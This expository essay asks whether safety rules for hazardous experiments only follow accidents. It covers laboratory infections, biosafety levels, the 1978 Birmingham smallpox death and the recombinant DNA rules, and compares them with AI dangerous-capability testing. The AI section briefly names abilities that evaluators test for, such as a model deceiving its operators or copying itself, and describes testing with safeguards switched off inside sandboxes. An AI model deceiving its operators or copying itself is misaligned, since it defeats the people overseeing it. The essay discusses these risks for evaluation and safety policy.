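# Why safety rules for hazardous experiments usually follow accidents, and whether AI testing can do better

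## The pattern, and how to tell whether it is real

Safety rules for experiments are the requirements scientists must meet before and during work that could injure them or others. They specify, for example, where a laboratory may open a tube of live virus, how much of an explosive compound a student may make at once, and who must approve a procedure before it begins. People often claim that these rules are written only after an accident has injured somebody and an inquiry has followed. If that is true, it is bad news for new kinds of experiment, where there are no past accidents to learn from. One new kind tests artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities, and some of those tests reached real people and computer systems in 2026.

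The claim that safety rules follow accidents is old outside laboratories. American miners have a saying, quoted in a History News Network article on mine safety, that "safety laws are written with the blood of miners". *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (2014), by the Duke University historian Edward Balleisen, lists nineteenth-century mining and railway accidents, and later poisonous medicines, London's killer fogs and the chemical disasters at Seveso and Bhopal, along with the regulations that followed each. University chemistry seems to fit too. The US National Research Council published *Safe Science* (2014) after serious and sometimes fatal accidents had pushed government agencies and professional societies to re-examine university laboratories. Ménard and Trant write in *A review and critique of academic lab safety research* that calls for reflection usually follow such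 accidents.

Scholars of regulation have repeated the claim more often than they have tested it. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, called it a "commonplace assertion". Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, quoted them as saying that hardly anyone had examined it.

### Where a rule can come from

A safety rule may follow serious harm, as when people die or fall ill and the authorities forbid whatever caused it. It may also follow public alarm or a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Or it may come from foresight alone, when someone reasons that a thing could cause a harm that no one has yet suffered or narrowly escaped.

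The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island was a near miss for public health. It exposed poor management, design faults and operator mistakes, but according to *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), the average radiation dose to residents within fifty miles was less than one percent of what they receive each year from natural background radiation. Public alarm can also lead to safety rules without an accident. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, about the Chicago meat trade, made it easier to pass the US Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906.

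Many rules have mixed origins. The US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 is usually described as a response to a disaster in 1937, when a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred Americans. But the records listed in Carpenter and Sin's history of the Act include Senate hearings from December 1933, nearly four years before the deaths. The disaster may well have determined when the law passed and how strict it was, though the idea of a new law came earlier. So each case needs at least two dates, the date the rule was first seriously proposed and the date it became binding.

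The absence of a crisis does not prove foresight, either. Balleisen and colleagues fairly cite the US Acid Rain Program of 1990 as a regulatory change that no crisis preceded, but the program came late, after acid rain had done years of slow, undramatic damage to lakes.

Learning from accidents can be reasonable. Morone and Woodhouse point out that people and governments normally improve their decisions about complicated things by trial and error. This works badly when one error can harm a great many people, when the damage is permanent, or when the harm takes years to show. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate. Delaying a safety rule until after an accident does the most harm when experiments have these features.

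### Hazard, risk, containment and review

A hazard is something that can cause harm, however unlikely the harm is. Risk combines the chance of harm with its size. The WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) illustrates the difference with a vial of blood containing Ebola virus. The virus is a hazard wherever the vial sits, but it poses no risk to the staff until they come into contact with the blood. The risk therefore depends on the virus, the procedure and the skill of the person doing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI, defines risk in almost the same words.

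Containment means the barriers that keep a hazard inside the experiment, such as a ventilated cabinet, a sealed building or, for an AI model, an isolated computer system. A near miss occurs when a barrier fails but nobody is harmed. The laboratory then learns something about its barriers that it could not have learned from a year without failures.

Prospective review means that someone other than the experimenter examines an experiment's hazards before it starts and has the power to change or stop it. An inspection after the experiment has started does not count, and neither does advice the experimenter is free to ignore. A laboratory can have safety rules without prospective review. It might forbid eating at the bench and require goggles, but still let any member of staff begin any experiment without telling anyone. A field's first safety rule and its first prospective review can be decades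 apart.

### The missing accidents

A study of safety rules that starts from accidents will miss the rules that prevented them. Suppose there are a hundred hazards. For fifty of them, somebody writes a rule in advance, and the rules work. Ten of the other fifty lead to an accident, and a rule follows each time. A historian who starts from the famous accidents will find that all ten rules came late, although fifty of the sixty rules were written in advance. The numbers are invented, but any list that begins with disasters has this selection problem. Balleisen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose cases for their book in which some change had typically followed a crisis. That suits their purpose, which was to learn how crises change regulation, but it cannot show how often rules come early.

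The same bias affects evidence from near misses. After a tank explodes, investigators go through its records and nearly always find earlier warnings, but nobody checks whether the tanks that did not explode had just as many.

Morone and Woodhouse asked why risky civilian technologies had produced no catastrophe in the United States. They considered four possible explanations: luck, harm that had yet to appear, one-off reactions that yielded no general lessons, and deliberate prevention. They looked for deliberate prevention in five fields and found more of it than they had expected. But one of the five was the greenhouse effect, where it now seems more likely that the harm had yet to appear. The absence of a catastrophe therefore does not by itself show that foresight worked. The feared harm may also have been impossible all along, in which case the early rule was wasted effort. Policymakers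 can act early and risk a useless rule, or wait for evidence and risk the harm, a choice that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma".

The claim that rules follow accidents would be weaker if a good number of rules had been binding before anyone suffered the harm in question. Accidents that changed nothing would also count against it. Balleisen and colleagues suggest mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible examples, and Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, adds that some crises bring only cosmetic change.

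*Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* (Kahn, 2007) tests the pattern directly, though in legislators rather than laboratories. It examines votes in the US House of Representatives after Love Canal, Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The study compared votes on 15 bills that followed these disasters with the voting record on 380 pieces of environmental legislation from 1973 to 2002 (*Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress*, 2007). On average, representatives were less likely to support the bills tied to the disasters, though liberal members from the Northeast were the most likely to become more supportive. This is evidence against the view that disasters shock politicians into agreement, but it fits better with the view that disasters put bills on the agenda, since all 15 came up for a vote.

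Timing alone is weak evidence that an accident led to a rule. According to Balleisen, regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more. Most fields will have an accident of some sort in that time, so a rule that follows an accident may not be a response to it. Showing the connection requires evidence from minutes, preambles and letters that the people who wrote the rule had that accident in mind.

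### Six questions about a review body

A review body is the committee, office or panel that carries out prospective review. Some do a great deal and others almost nothing, and their names don't show which. Six questions help to tell them apart, whether the experiment involves a virus, an explosive or an AI model.

1. What triggers review? The trigger is the condition that decides which experiments must go to the body: a named microbe, a quantity of material, a type of procedure. A list of dangerous microbes, for instance, lets through a dangerous procedure on a microbe that nobody listed.
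2. Who reviews? At US research institutions, local institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) review recombinant DNA work, in which scientists join genetic material from different sources. WHO describes a biosafety committee as an independent review group that reports to senior management, which makes it independent of the experimenter but not of the employer.
3. What must the experimenter submit? It may be a one-page form. It may be a hazard analysis, a written, step-by-step account of what could go wrong in a procedure and what prevents it. Or it may be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the activity is safe enough to go ahead.
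4. Can the body refuse? Among the questions in WHO's scheme for assessing risk is whether the work should "not proceed at all". A body that can only recommend gloves has no way to act on the answer.
5. Does a changed experiment return for review? Scientists alter their plans as results come in, and an approval for ten millilitres may be a poor guide to ten litres.
6. Do people report near misses, and does the body see the reports? The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal investigator of chemical accidents, reported 120 accidents in academic research laboratories between 2001 and 2018. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers, in AIChE's *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia*, remarks that so low a figure could mean that accidents are rare or that laboratories under-report them.

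### What a clean record is worth

A laboratory that has never had an accident may be safe or may have been lucky, and a short calculation puts a limit on how much the record can prove. Suppose that every run of an experiment carries the same chance p of an accident, and that the runs do not affect one another. One run passes safely with probability 1 − p, so n runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Now find the value of p at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty piece of luck:

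(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. Hence np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Any larger p would make the clean record even less likely, so 3/n serves as the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who read about operations with no complications, and said it was valid for n above 30.

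If a laboratory has run a procedure 300 times without an accident, the upper limit on the accident rate is 3/300, or one percent (the exact equation gives 0.99 percent). That record is still compatible with about thirty accidents in the next 3,000 runs. By 1988, Morone and Woodhouse could describe thousands of recombinant DNA experiments with no known health problems. If there had been 6,000, the limit would have been one accident in every 2,000 experiments, which is reassuring if an accident means a sore throat but not if it means an epidemic. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million runs without an accident.

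The figure 3/n is an upper limit, not a best estimate, and some statisticians dislike how people use it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for starting from everything already known about the danger and carrying the whole range of uncertainty forward, because a deliberately cautious bound can mislead when used in a further calculation. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining several such limits gives a result more pessimistic than the 95 percent label implies.

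For new experiments, assuming a constant p is a bigger problem than either objection. A laboratory that changes the microbe, the scale or the equipment starts a new series of trials with n at zero, so the rule sets no limit. AI testers are often in this position because each new model may be able to do things the last one could not.

### Testing AI models for dangerous abilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something harmful, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a weapon. An AI evaluator is the organisation or team that runs the test, inside or outside the company that built the model. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out plans for a state evaluator that would test for help with cybercrime and with biological or chemical misuse, and for abilities that could make a model hard to control, such as deceiving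 its operators or copying itself. Some evaluations are sets of written questions, while others test agents, which are AI models that use tools to act over many steps. In a typical hacking test, the evaluator gives the agent a command line, a practice network and a goal, such as finding a file hidden on another machine. The agent scans the network, tries a way in, reads the error message and tries something else. Containment here usually means a sandbox, a computer system that restricts the agent's access to the internet and to other people's files.

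Evaluators may also switch off the model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters to catch what gets past the training, so a model's refusal to attack the practice network shows that its safeguards work but reveals very little about whether it could attack. Evaluators need to know whether it could because safeguards fail. The UK government wrote in 2023 that safeguards could not stop determined people from misusing the AI systems of the day, and it also worried that evaluators underestimate what systems can do. A test without safeguards gives a better idea of the worst case. It also removes one of the barriers between a capable agent and the outside world while the agent is pursuing a harmful goal on instruction, so containment depends more on the sandbox. How to build sandboxes that can be relied on this much is still unsettled, and *The 2026 Singapore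 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July, lists secure evaluation infrastructure among the subjects that still need research.

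## Infections among laboratory workers and the biosafety levels

Microbiologists began to catch diseases from their cultures almost as soon as they learned to grow them. *A Short History of Occupational Disease* (Petts, Wren and colleagues, 2021) dates the first recorded laboratory infection, a case of typhoid, to 1885. Laboratory cases of brucellosis, tetanus, cholera and diphtheria followed within twenty years. In 1915 Kisskalt published the first survey of such infections, which listed fifty cases of typhoid, six of them fatal.

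Remedies also appeared early. In 1905 Robert Koch described a safety cabinet, an enclosed workspace that keeps airborne microbes away from the worker. In 1915 Paneth recommended using a rubber bulb instead of pipetting by mouth, in which workers suck liquid up a glass tube and can catch typhoid by accidentally swallowing some. In the first laboratory safety manual, published in Germany in 1919, Fricke advised staff to wear long-sleeved gowns, keep food out of the laboratory and avoid mouth pipetting. For decades most laboratories ignored much of this advice. Safety cabinets came into wide use only in the late 1960s, and Petts and colleagues report that 62 percent of laboratories still pipetted by mouth in the 1960s, with no improvement by 1977.

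A rubber bulb costs next to nothing, so expense cannot be the reason. Part of the explanation may be that microbiologists saw infection as a personal failing. The National Research Council's *Biosafety In The Laboratory* (1989) describes a 1941 survey by Meyer and Eddie of 74 American laboratory workers with brucellosis. Meyer and Eddie called handling the bacterium "eminently dangerous to laboratory workers", yet they blamed a number of the cases on carelessness or poor technique. A worker who expects to be blamed has a good reason to hide an infection.

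### Counting the infections

Two American microbiologists, Sulkin and Pike, sent a questionnaire to 5,000 laboratories to count infections that the laboratories had not published. In 1951 they reported 1,342 cases, only a third of which had appeared in print. (Petts and colleagues give 1,275 for the same survey.) Pike and others continued the count, which reached 3,921 infections and 164 deaths by 1976. A 1978 paper added 158 infections and four deaths, bringing the totals since 1930 to 4,079 infections and 168 deaths, or about one death for every 24 infections. These totals appear in the introduction to the US biosafety manual, as reproduced in UNC's *Biological Safety Manual*.

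Only 16 percent of the infections in the 1951 survey followed a documented accident, usually with a pipette or a syringe. The share stayed below 20 percent in later totals, so a safety programme that relied on accident reports would have missed at least four in five infections. Most of the infected people had simply worked with the microbe and had most likely inhaled it as an aerosol, a mist of droplets too fine to see. *Assessing the evidence for effective biosafety risk management in Coxiella burnetii research* describes an outbreak in 1940 in which 15 of the 153 people working in one building of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) developed Q fever within 54 days. Fifteen separate accidents are unlikely to explain that outbreak.

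Many laboratories chose not to report infections to the surveys, or never tested their staff for mild ones, so 4,079 is a minimum. The surveys also rarely recorded how many people had been at work, so nobody could calculate an infection rate. These gaps make later improvement hard to judge. Harding and Byers searched the world's literature for the following twenty years and found 1,267 infections with symptoms and 22 deaths. The lower count may not mean that laboratories had become safer, because it included only published cases, and only a third of the cases in the 1951 survey had been published. If that proportion still held, the true figure would be about 3,800 in twenty years, against 4,079 in forty-eight. The proportion may well have changed, but the published counts cannot show whether safety improved.

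Compulsory reporting in Canada makes it possible to calculate a rate of reported laboratory exposures. Licensed laboratories there must report exposures, and a national system has monitored the reports since 2015, as Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues (2023) explain in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022*. They counted 40 exposure incidents in 2022, or 38 per 1,000 active licences. Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, counted 71 in 2024, or 67.5 per 1,000. It is unclear whether laboratories had become less careful or more willing to report incidents.

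The Canadian system also records near misses. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* reports 322 incidents that exposed 668 people, nine of whom fell ill. Sulkin and Pike's method would have found at most the nine illnesses in the same laboratories.

### Arnold Wedum at Camp Detrick

The US Army's biological weapons laboratory at Camp Detrick, Maryland, took laboratory infections seriously decades before most civilian laboratories did. Arnold Wedum directed its industrial health and safety programme from 1944 to 1969. By 1955 his division had 25 to 30 staff, which made it the largest biological safety organisation assembled until then, according to *A History of the American Biological Safety Association* by Barbeito and Kruse, who had both worked at Detrick.

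Kruse described how Detrick prepared to scale up a culture of a weapons microbe from a test tube to a 10,000-litre vessel. Before anyone handled the infectious strain, staff reviewed the whole procedure, pressurised the equipment to look for gas leaks, and rehearsed every step many times with harmless bacteria. These precautions were meant to find failures before they could infect anyone, but they may not have amounted to prospective review in the full sense, because Barbeito and Kruse do not say who carried out the review or whether the reviewers could refuse.

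After a dropped glass culture dish led to five tularemia infections, three without symptoms, Wedum's staff re-enacted the accident with twenty dishes of a harmless bacterium. Air samplers picked up the bacterium 70 feet away along a hallway. The obvious way to clean up, spraying disinfectant on the broken glass, created a second aerosol. Plastic dishes released less aerosol, and Detrick switched to them.

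Even Detrick could not explain most of its infections. A statistical study with New York University, reported in 1957, found too little data to identify specific causes, although staff cooperated well and knew that nobody would punish them for reporting an exposure. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Health and Safety Risks of the New USAMRIID High-Containment Facilities* (2010) found fewer infections in each successive period since the 1940s and credited better practices, equipment and engineering. At a conference in 1960, however, Detrick's own safety staff attributed a significant reduction to improved experimental vaccines. If vaccines were responsible, other laboratories could not get the same protection against a microbe that nobody has identified, because no vaccine for it would exist.

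In 1966 Wedum set out four indicators for judging how dangerous a microbe was to work with. Kruse and Barbeito, in the second part of *A History of the American Biological Safety Association*, list them:

1. the number of laboratory infections it had already caused;
2. the dose that infects a human, which Wedum assumed to be about the same as the dose that infects an animal;
3. whether inoculated animals infect healthy ones caged with them or nearby;
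4. whether inoculated animals shed the microbe in urine or faeces.

The first indicator is a count of past victims, but a laboratory can estimate the other three by studying animals before any worker falls ill. Wedum could therefore rank a microbe with no accident record, provided that somebody had already isolated it and knew to test it.

Very little of this reached civilian laboratories at first. Wedum's staff organised the first biological safety conference in April 1955, for fourteen people from the Army's three biological warfare sites. Security officers cleared the papers in advance, and only people with secret clearances could attend. Unclassified sessions began in 1957. In 1964, twenty years after Wedum had started, the conference dropped classified material altogether, and the two agencies that later wrote the national guidelines, NIH and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention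 (CDC), sent people for the first time.

Secrecy only partly explains why some laboratories still pipetted by mouth in 1977. Barbeito and Kruse list papers on the dangers of pipettes, syringes and centrifuges that Detrick staff published in ordinary scientific journals from 1955. By 1977 the earliest of these had been available for two decades, and Fricke's work for nearly six.

### From Marburg to four levels

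In August 1967 laboratory workers in Marburg, Frankfurt and Belgrade fell ill with a haemorrhagic fever that no doctor had seen before. They had been cutting up African green monkeys from Uganda to obtain kidney cells for polio vaccine. *Forty-Five Years of Marburg Virus Research* reports that 25 people caught the disease directly and six caught it from them. Seven of the 31 died. Within three months scientists had isolated the cause, a new virus.

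Wedum's indicators would not have helped beforehand, because the microbe was not yet known. The same is true of any trigger based on a list of dangerous organisms. A rule about the material, such as treating all fresh tissue from wild monkeys as infectious, might have protected the workers.

CDC had no suitable laboratory when the outbreak began. Henry and Murphy (2017), in *Etymologia*, recount that it borrowed a mobile containment unit from NIH and set it up in the car park. In 1969 CDC opened its first permanent high-containment laboratory. CDC itself describes the laboratory as a response to Marburg, so in this case more than timing links the precaution to the accident.

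The first US classification of microbes by hazard also dates from 1969, though its connection with Marburg is less clear. *Classification of Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard* sorted human pathogens into four classes by how they spread and how severe a disease they cause. In 1984, CDC and NIH built on it in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, the manual that defines the four biosafety levels. Each level includes the requirements of the one below.

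| Level | Microbes | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to make healthy adults ill, such as *Bacillus subtilis* | Open bench; hand-washing; daily cleaning of work surfaces; no eating and no mouth pipetting |
| 2 | Moderate risk, mostly through swallowing, needle wounds or splashes, such as salmonella and hepatitis B | Open bench for most work; a safety cabinet for procedures likely to create aerosols |
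| 3 | Able to infect through the air and cause serious or fatal disease, such as tuberculosis | Controlled entry; ventilation that draws air into the laboratory |
| 4 | Exotic, often fatal and without treatment, such as Lassa and Marburg viruses | A sealed cabinet or full-body suit; airlocks; a change of clothes and a shower; double filtering of exhaust air; treatment of waste |

The biosafety level depends on the procedure as well as the microbe, because growing a large volume or spinning it in a centrifuge creates more aerosol than looking at a slide. The manual makes the laboratory director responsible for choosing the level. The manual is advisory in most circumstances, and the levels alone do not require anyone outside the laboratory to review an experiment before it starts. Separate NIH guidelines established the institutional biosafety committees that review recombinant DNA experiments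 in advance.

Eight years after CDC published its classification of microbes, some of its own laboratories were still unsuitable for the microbes handled in them. After two employees died of Rocky Mountain spotted fever, the agency appointed a task force in March 1977 to inspect its buildings. CDC's *Report on Biosafety at the Center for Disease Control* (1977) found that staff were handling class 3 microbes, and potentially class 4, in rooms designed for class 2. In the virology building, all but two of the safety cabinets had an airflow below 50 feet a minute, when the standard was 75. To save money, the agency shut off the cabinets' airflow between 4:30 and 5:00 in the afternoon, and 23 percent of the workers who used them had been caught in the middle of an experiment. The only "clean" lunch room looked out on racks of contaminated material waiting for sterilisation. The task force asked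 for new buildings, a separate biosafety office and a committee to advise it.

### Birmingham, 1978

Britain set up a national review body for dangerous microbes after smallpox virus escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and two people died. A working party under Sir George Godber then found 115 establishments that held microbes in the most dangerous category, including 19 that held smallpox virus. Each had been responsible for its own safety in work on human diseases. On Godber's recommendation, the government created the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group (DPAG), a panel of experts that first met in November 1975. DPAG advised the health department which laboratories should work with the listed microbes and on what conditions, though laboratories took part voluntarily.

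Janet Parker, a 40-year-old photographer at the University of Birmingham Medical School, fell ill on 11 August 1978. She worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory that the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group had inspected and the health department had approved. She died of smallpox on 11 September. Her mother caught it and recovered, and the authorities quarantined more than 300 people.

The government asked Professor R. A. Shooter to investigate. In *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence*, Shooter (1980) had no doubt that the virus came from the laboratory but could not establish how it reached Parker. It may have travelled up a service duct to a room where she used the telephone, or a visitor may have carried it to her. Magistrates later dismissed a prosecution of the university, which disputed much of the report. Four of the six members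 of Shooter's team also sat on DPAG, so they were partly investigating themselves, though they were not lenient towards it.

DPAG's knowledge of the laboratory came from one half-day visit in February 1976. The inspector saw no smallpox work in progress. He tested the airflow in the safety cabinet and talked to Henry Bedson, the virologist in charge, who had a reputation for care. Bedson assured him that only four named people would handle the virus. The inspector did not go through the safety code item by item or notice the panel that covered the service duct. Staff regularly carried virus out of the inner smallpox room to reach the incubators and the centrifuge, but he neither heard nor asked about work with tissue cultures, and he assumed that the smallpox work did not need a low-speed centrifuge.

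Nobody mentioned the 1966 outbreak either, in which 73 people in the region caught a milder form of smallpox. The first was probably a photographer who worked in the same darkroom Parker later used. Shooter thought the laboratory was a likely source of that outbreak too. The investigators found no sign that the university had held a formal inquiry into it.

The inspector reported that the laboratory had no airlock, shower, changing room or double-ended steriliser, all of which the code called for. DPAG recommended approval anyway, relying on Bedson's reputation and on the experts' belief that people had long worked safely with smallpox in worse conditions. Even a record without accidents would have been weak evidence of safety, and this one included the London deaths. In June 1978 Bedson made the same argument to the World Health Organization, citing the long history of laboratory work with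 smallpox.

DPAG attached one sensible condition, that the laboratory should seek fresh clearance if its staff, facilities or programme changed significantly, and all three did. Bedson became a full professor and handed the experiments to a doctoral student who was not among the four named people. She told the inquiry that he had never supervised her work with live smallpox virus. Staff did some of the work outside the safety cabinet and handled equipment elsewhere with gloves they had not disinfected. In May 1978 another 22 strains arrived, and the laboratory hurried through them because its smallpox work was due to end in December. Shooter believed that one of these strains killed Parker. Nobody told DPAG about any of this, and nobody reinspected the laboratory in two years.

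A second set of reviewers, from WHO, visited in May 1978 and reported "considerable reservations", above all about the building. WHO wrote to Bedson but not to the health department or the university, and it did not ask him to stop, partly because it valued his research. Bedson kept the findings from DPAG and the health department, and told the university only after Parker's diagnosis. He was a member of DPAG and had helped draft its code for pox viruses. He was also the laboratory's safety officer and chaired the university committee on dangerous microbes, which had not met since February 1977. Shooter thought these events probably contributed to Bedson's death that year.

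Shooter traced DPAG's bad advice to three faults: it did not know the conditions in the laboratory, it did not foresee that practices would change after the visit, and it used its discretion to waive barriers without requiring anything equivalent. He recommended a checklist for inspectors, interviews with the people who do the work, annual reviews and compulsory notification. In February 1979 a government spokesman told the House of Lords that DPAG and the Health and Safety Executive were re-inspecting the other laboratories (Hansard, 1979).

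### Whose infections led to rules

Petts and colleagues conclude that officials recognised the dangers and put controls in place only after outbreaks or many accumulated cases. The record mostly supports this. Detrick is a partial exception, because its staff looked for hazards in new procedures before using infectious material in them, long before any national guideline existed. But laboratory workers had already been catching diseases for sixty years when Wedum started, and Detrick had many infections of its own in the 1940s.

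Who was infected seems to have influenced safety rules more than how many were infected. According to the National Research Council's 1989 volume, CDC recorded 109 infections among its laboratory workers between 1947 and 1973 and none among their families or neighbours. Pike counted thousands of infections among laboratory workers, and these led to surveys, articles and voluntary advice. But Britain set up a national review body within about three years of a single outbreak that spread beyond the laboratory. Petts and colleagues likewise trace British legislation to the spread of infection into the wider population.

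One set of American rules does not fit the pattern. In 1974 the National Cancer Institute published safety standards for work with viruses that cause tumours in animals, with three levels of containment. The standards rested on what UNC's text calls a "hypothetical risk" of cancer in humans. Detrick also had some influence on them. At the 1971 biological safety conference, Everett Hanel, who had helped to run Wedum's programme, described safety checks on the institute's contractors. He or a colleague noted there that many of the employees found the safety cabinets too restrictive.

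## Recombinant DNA: review set up before any accident

Recombinant DNA research is the best-known case of safety review that came before any accident. In this research, scientists join DNA from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy it. Nobody was known to have fallen ill from it, but between 1971 and 1976 some of the people who developed the technique postponed their own experiments, argued about the hazards and helped NIH write rules requiring committees to review the work in advance.

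### The experiment Paul Berg put off

In 1970 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to join SV40 genes to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and put the result into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. She described the plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed because *E. coli* lives in the human gut and might carry tumour genes there. He telephoned Berg on 28 June to object, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991), a history by the man who directed NIH during the controversy.

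According to Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), Berg saw no real danger at first, but he consulted other scientists and had postponed the experiment by the end of 1971. His laboratory joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid but did not put the hybrid into bacteria or animal cells. In 1972 Mertz helped to find a much easier way of joining DNA. When someone at a meeting asked whether she had tried her new hybrids in *E. coli*, she said she had sterilised them, which meant giving up a chance to be the first person to clone a gene.

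SV40 had already contaminated some of the polio vaccine that millions of people received in the 1950s, though by 1973 scientists had seen no sign of extra cancers among them. Berg later had his staff tested for antibodies to the virus. Yi reports that all of them had antibodies, which meant they had been exposed, though none was ill. The modified *E. coli* was still hypothetical, but the tests showed that a virus in Berg's laboratory could reach the people working on it.

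### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids carrying genes for resistance to different antibiotics, and that bacteria had copied the combined plasmid. Two younger scientists asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. The discussion took about half an hour the next morning. Those present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem, and the Academy gave the task to Berg.

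Berg and a small group met for one day in April 1974. In July they published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where the strain did not already have it;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

The letter also asked scientists to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to plasmids, called for an international meeting, and asked NIH to appoint a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines. NIH established the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) that October. The pause was voluntary, but Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, found no known violation. Companies joined in too. Johnson, of the drug company Eli Lilly, recalled in 1983 that his organisation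 had stopped work until after the meeting.

The meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 scientists came, some 60 of them from outside the United States. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

A panel on plasmids proposed detailed restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infection, asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience with germs that cause epidemics. They admitted, rather sheepishly, that they probably had too little. Norton Zinder, who signed Berg's letter, said that most early recombinant DNA researchers had trained as biochemists or molecular biologists and did not know how to protect themselves from infection (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant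 DNA Research*).

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, argued that scientists should not only seal the room but also use bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside it. This "biological containment" made agreement easier because it offered a way to resume experiments that looked too dangerous for an ordinary laboratory.

On the third evening lawyers explained negligence and strict liability, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up running the rules. The organisers then worked late into the night on a statement, which said that most work should resume with safeguards matched to the hazard but that some experiments should still not go ahead. When Berg called the final vote, four or five people voted against the statement. They included Cohen, who objected to voting on wording he had not seen, and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure,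 who had signed the July letter. The RAC met for the first time immediately afterwards and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

### Matching experiments to containment

NIH issued its own guidelines in July 1976. They set minimum levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) and biological containment (EK1 to EK3) for each class of experiment. EK refers to *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain. The table follows the summary in the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

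| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few more precautions, such as not creating aerosols |
| P3 | The whole laboratory under negative air pressure |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out |
| EK1 | Ordinary K-12, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
| EK2 | K-12 altered so that about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
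| EK3 | An EK2 strain that has also passed feeding tests in animals |

The guidelines let scientists make up for weaker containment of one kind with stricter containment of the other. In a "shotgun" experiment, a scientist cuts up all of an animal's DNA and puts the unsorted pieces into bacteria. Under the 1976 guidelines, if the animal was a primate, the experiment needed either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. For cold-blooded vertebrates, P2 with EK2 was often enough. Primate DNA needed stricter containment because it seemed more likely to harbour something that could infect humans. Many biologists then believed that animals carried dormant tumour viruses in their own DNA, and a scientist working with unsorted pieces might copy such a virus by accident.

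An EK2 strain was a strong but incomplete barrier. A millilitre of dense *E. coli* culture contains roughly a billion bacteria. If one in 100 million survives, a one-millilitre spill leaves about ten survivors and a ten-litre spill leaves about 100,000, so the volume of the culture mattered as well as the strain.

### Cambridge and San Francisco

The NIH guidelines did not end local opposition to the research. In the summer of 1976, Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory alarmed the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, and the city council declared a moratorium on the riskier work. A board of Cambridge residents who were not scientists heard evidence from both sides for several months, then recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions. In early 1977 the council lifted the moratorium and passed an ordinance.

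At about the same time, scientists at UCSF broke the guidelines while racing other groups to clone the rat insulin gene. In January 1977 the RAC provisionally approved a new plasmid, pBR322, but the rules also required the NIH director to certify it. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months, heard about the approval through two telephone calls. He apparently did not know that approval and certification were different, and he started work. A colleague made the same mistake with the rat growth hormone gene.

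Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that nobody had certified the plasmid. The group went on studying the clones for about another month, so the breach was inadvertent only at the start. On 19 March, after his department head discussed the matter with NIH's deputy director, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. He then cloned the gene again with an older plasmid that NIH certified in April, and the university announced the success at a May press conference without mentioning the breach. *Science* magazine revealed it on 30 September.

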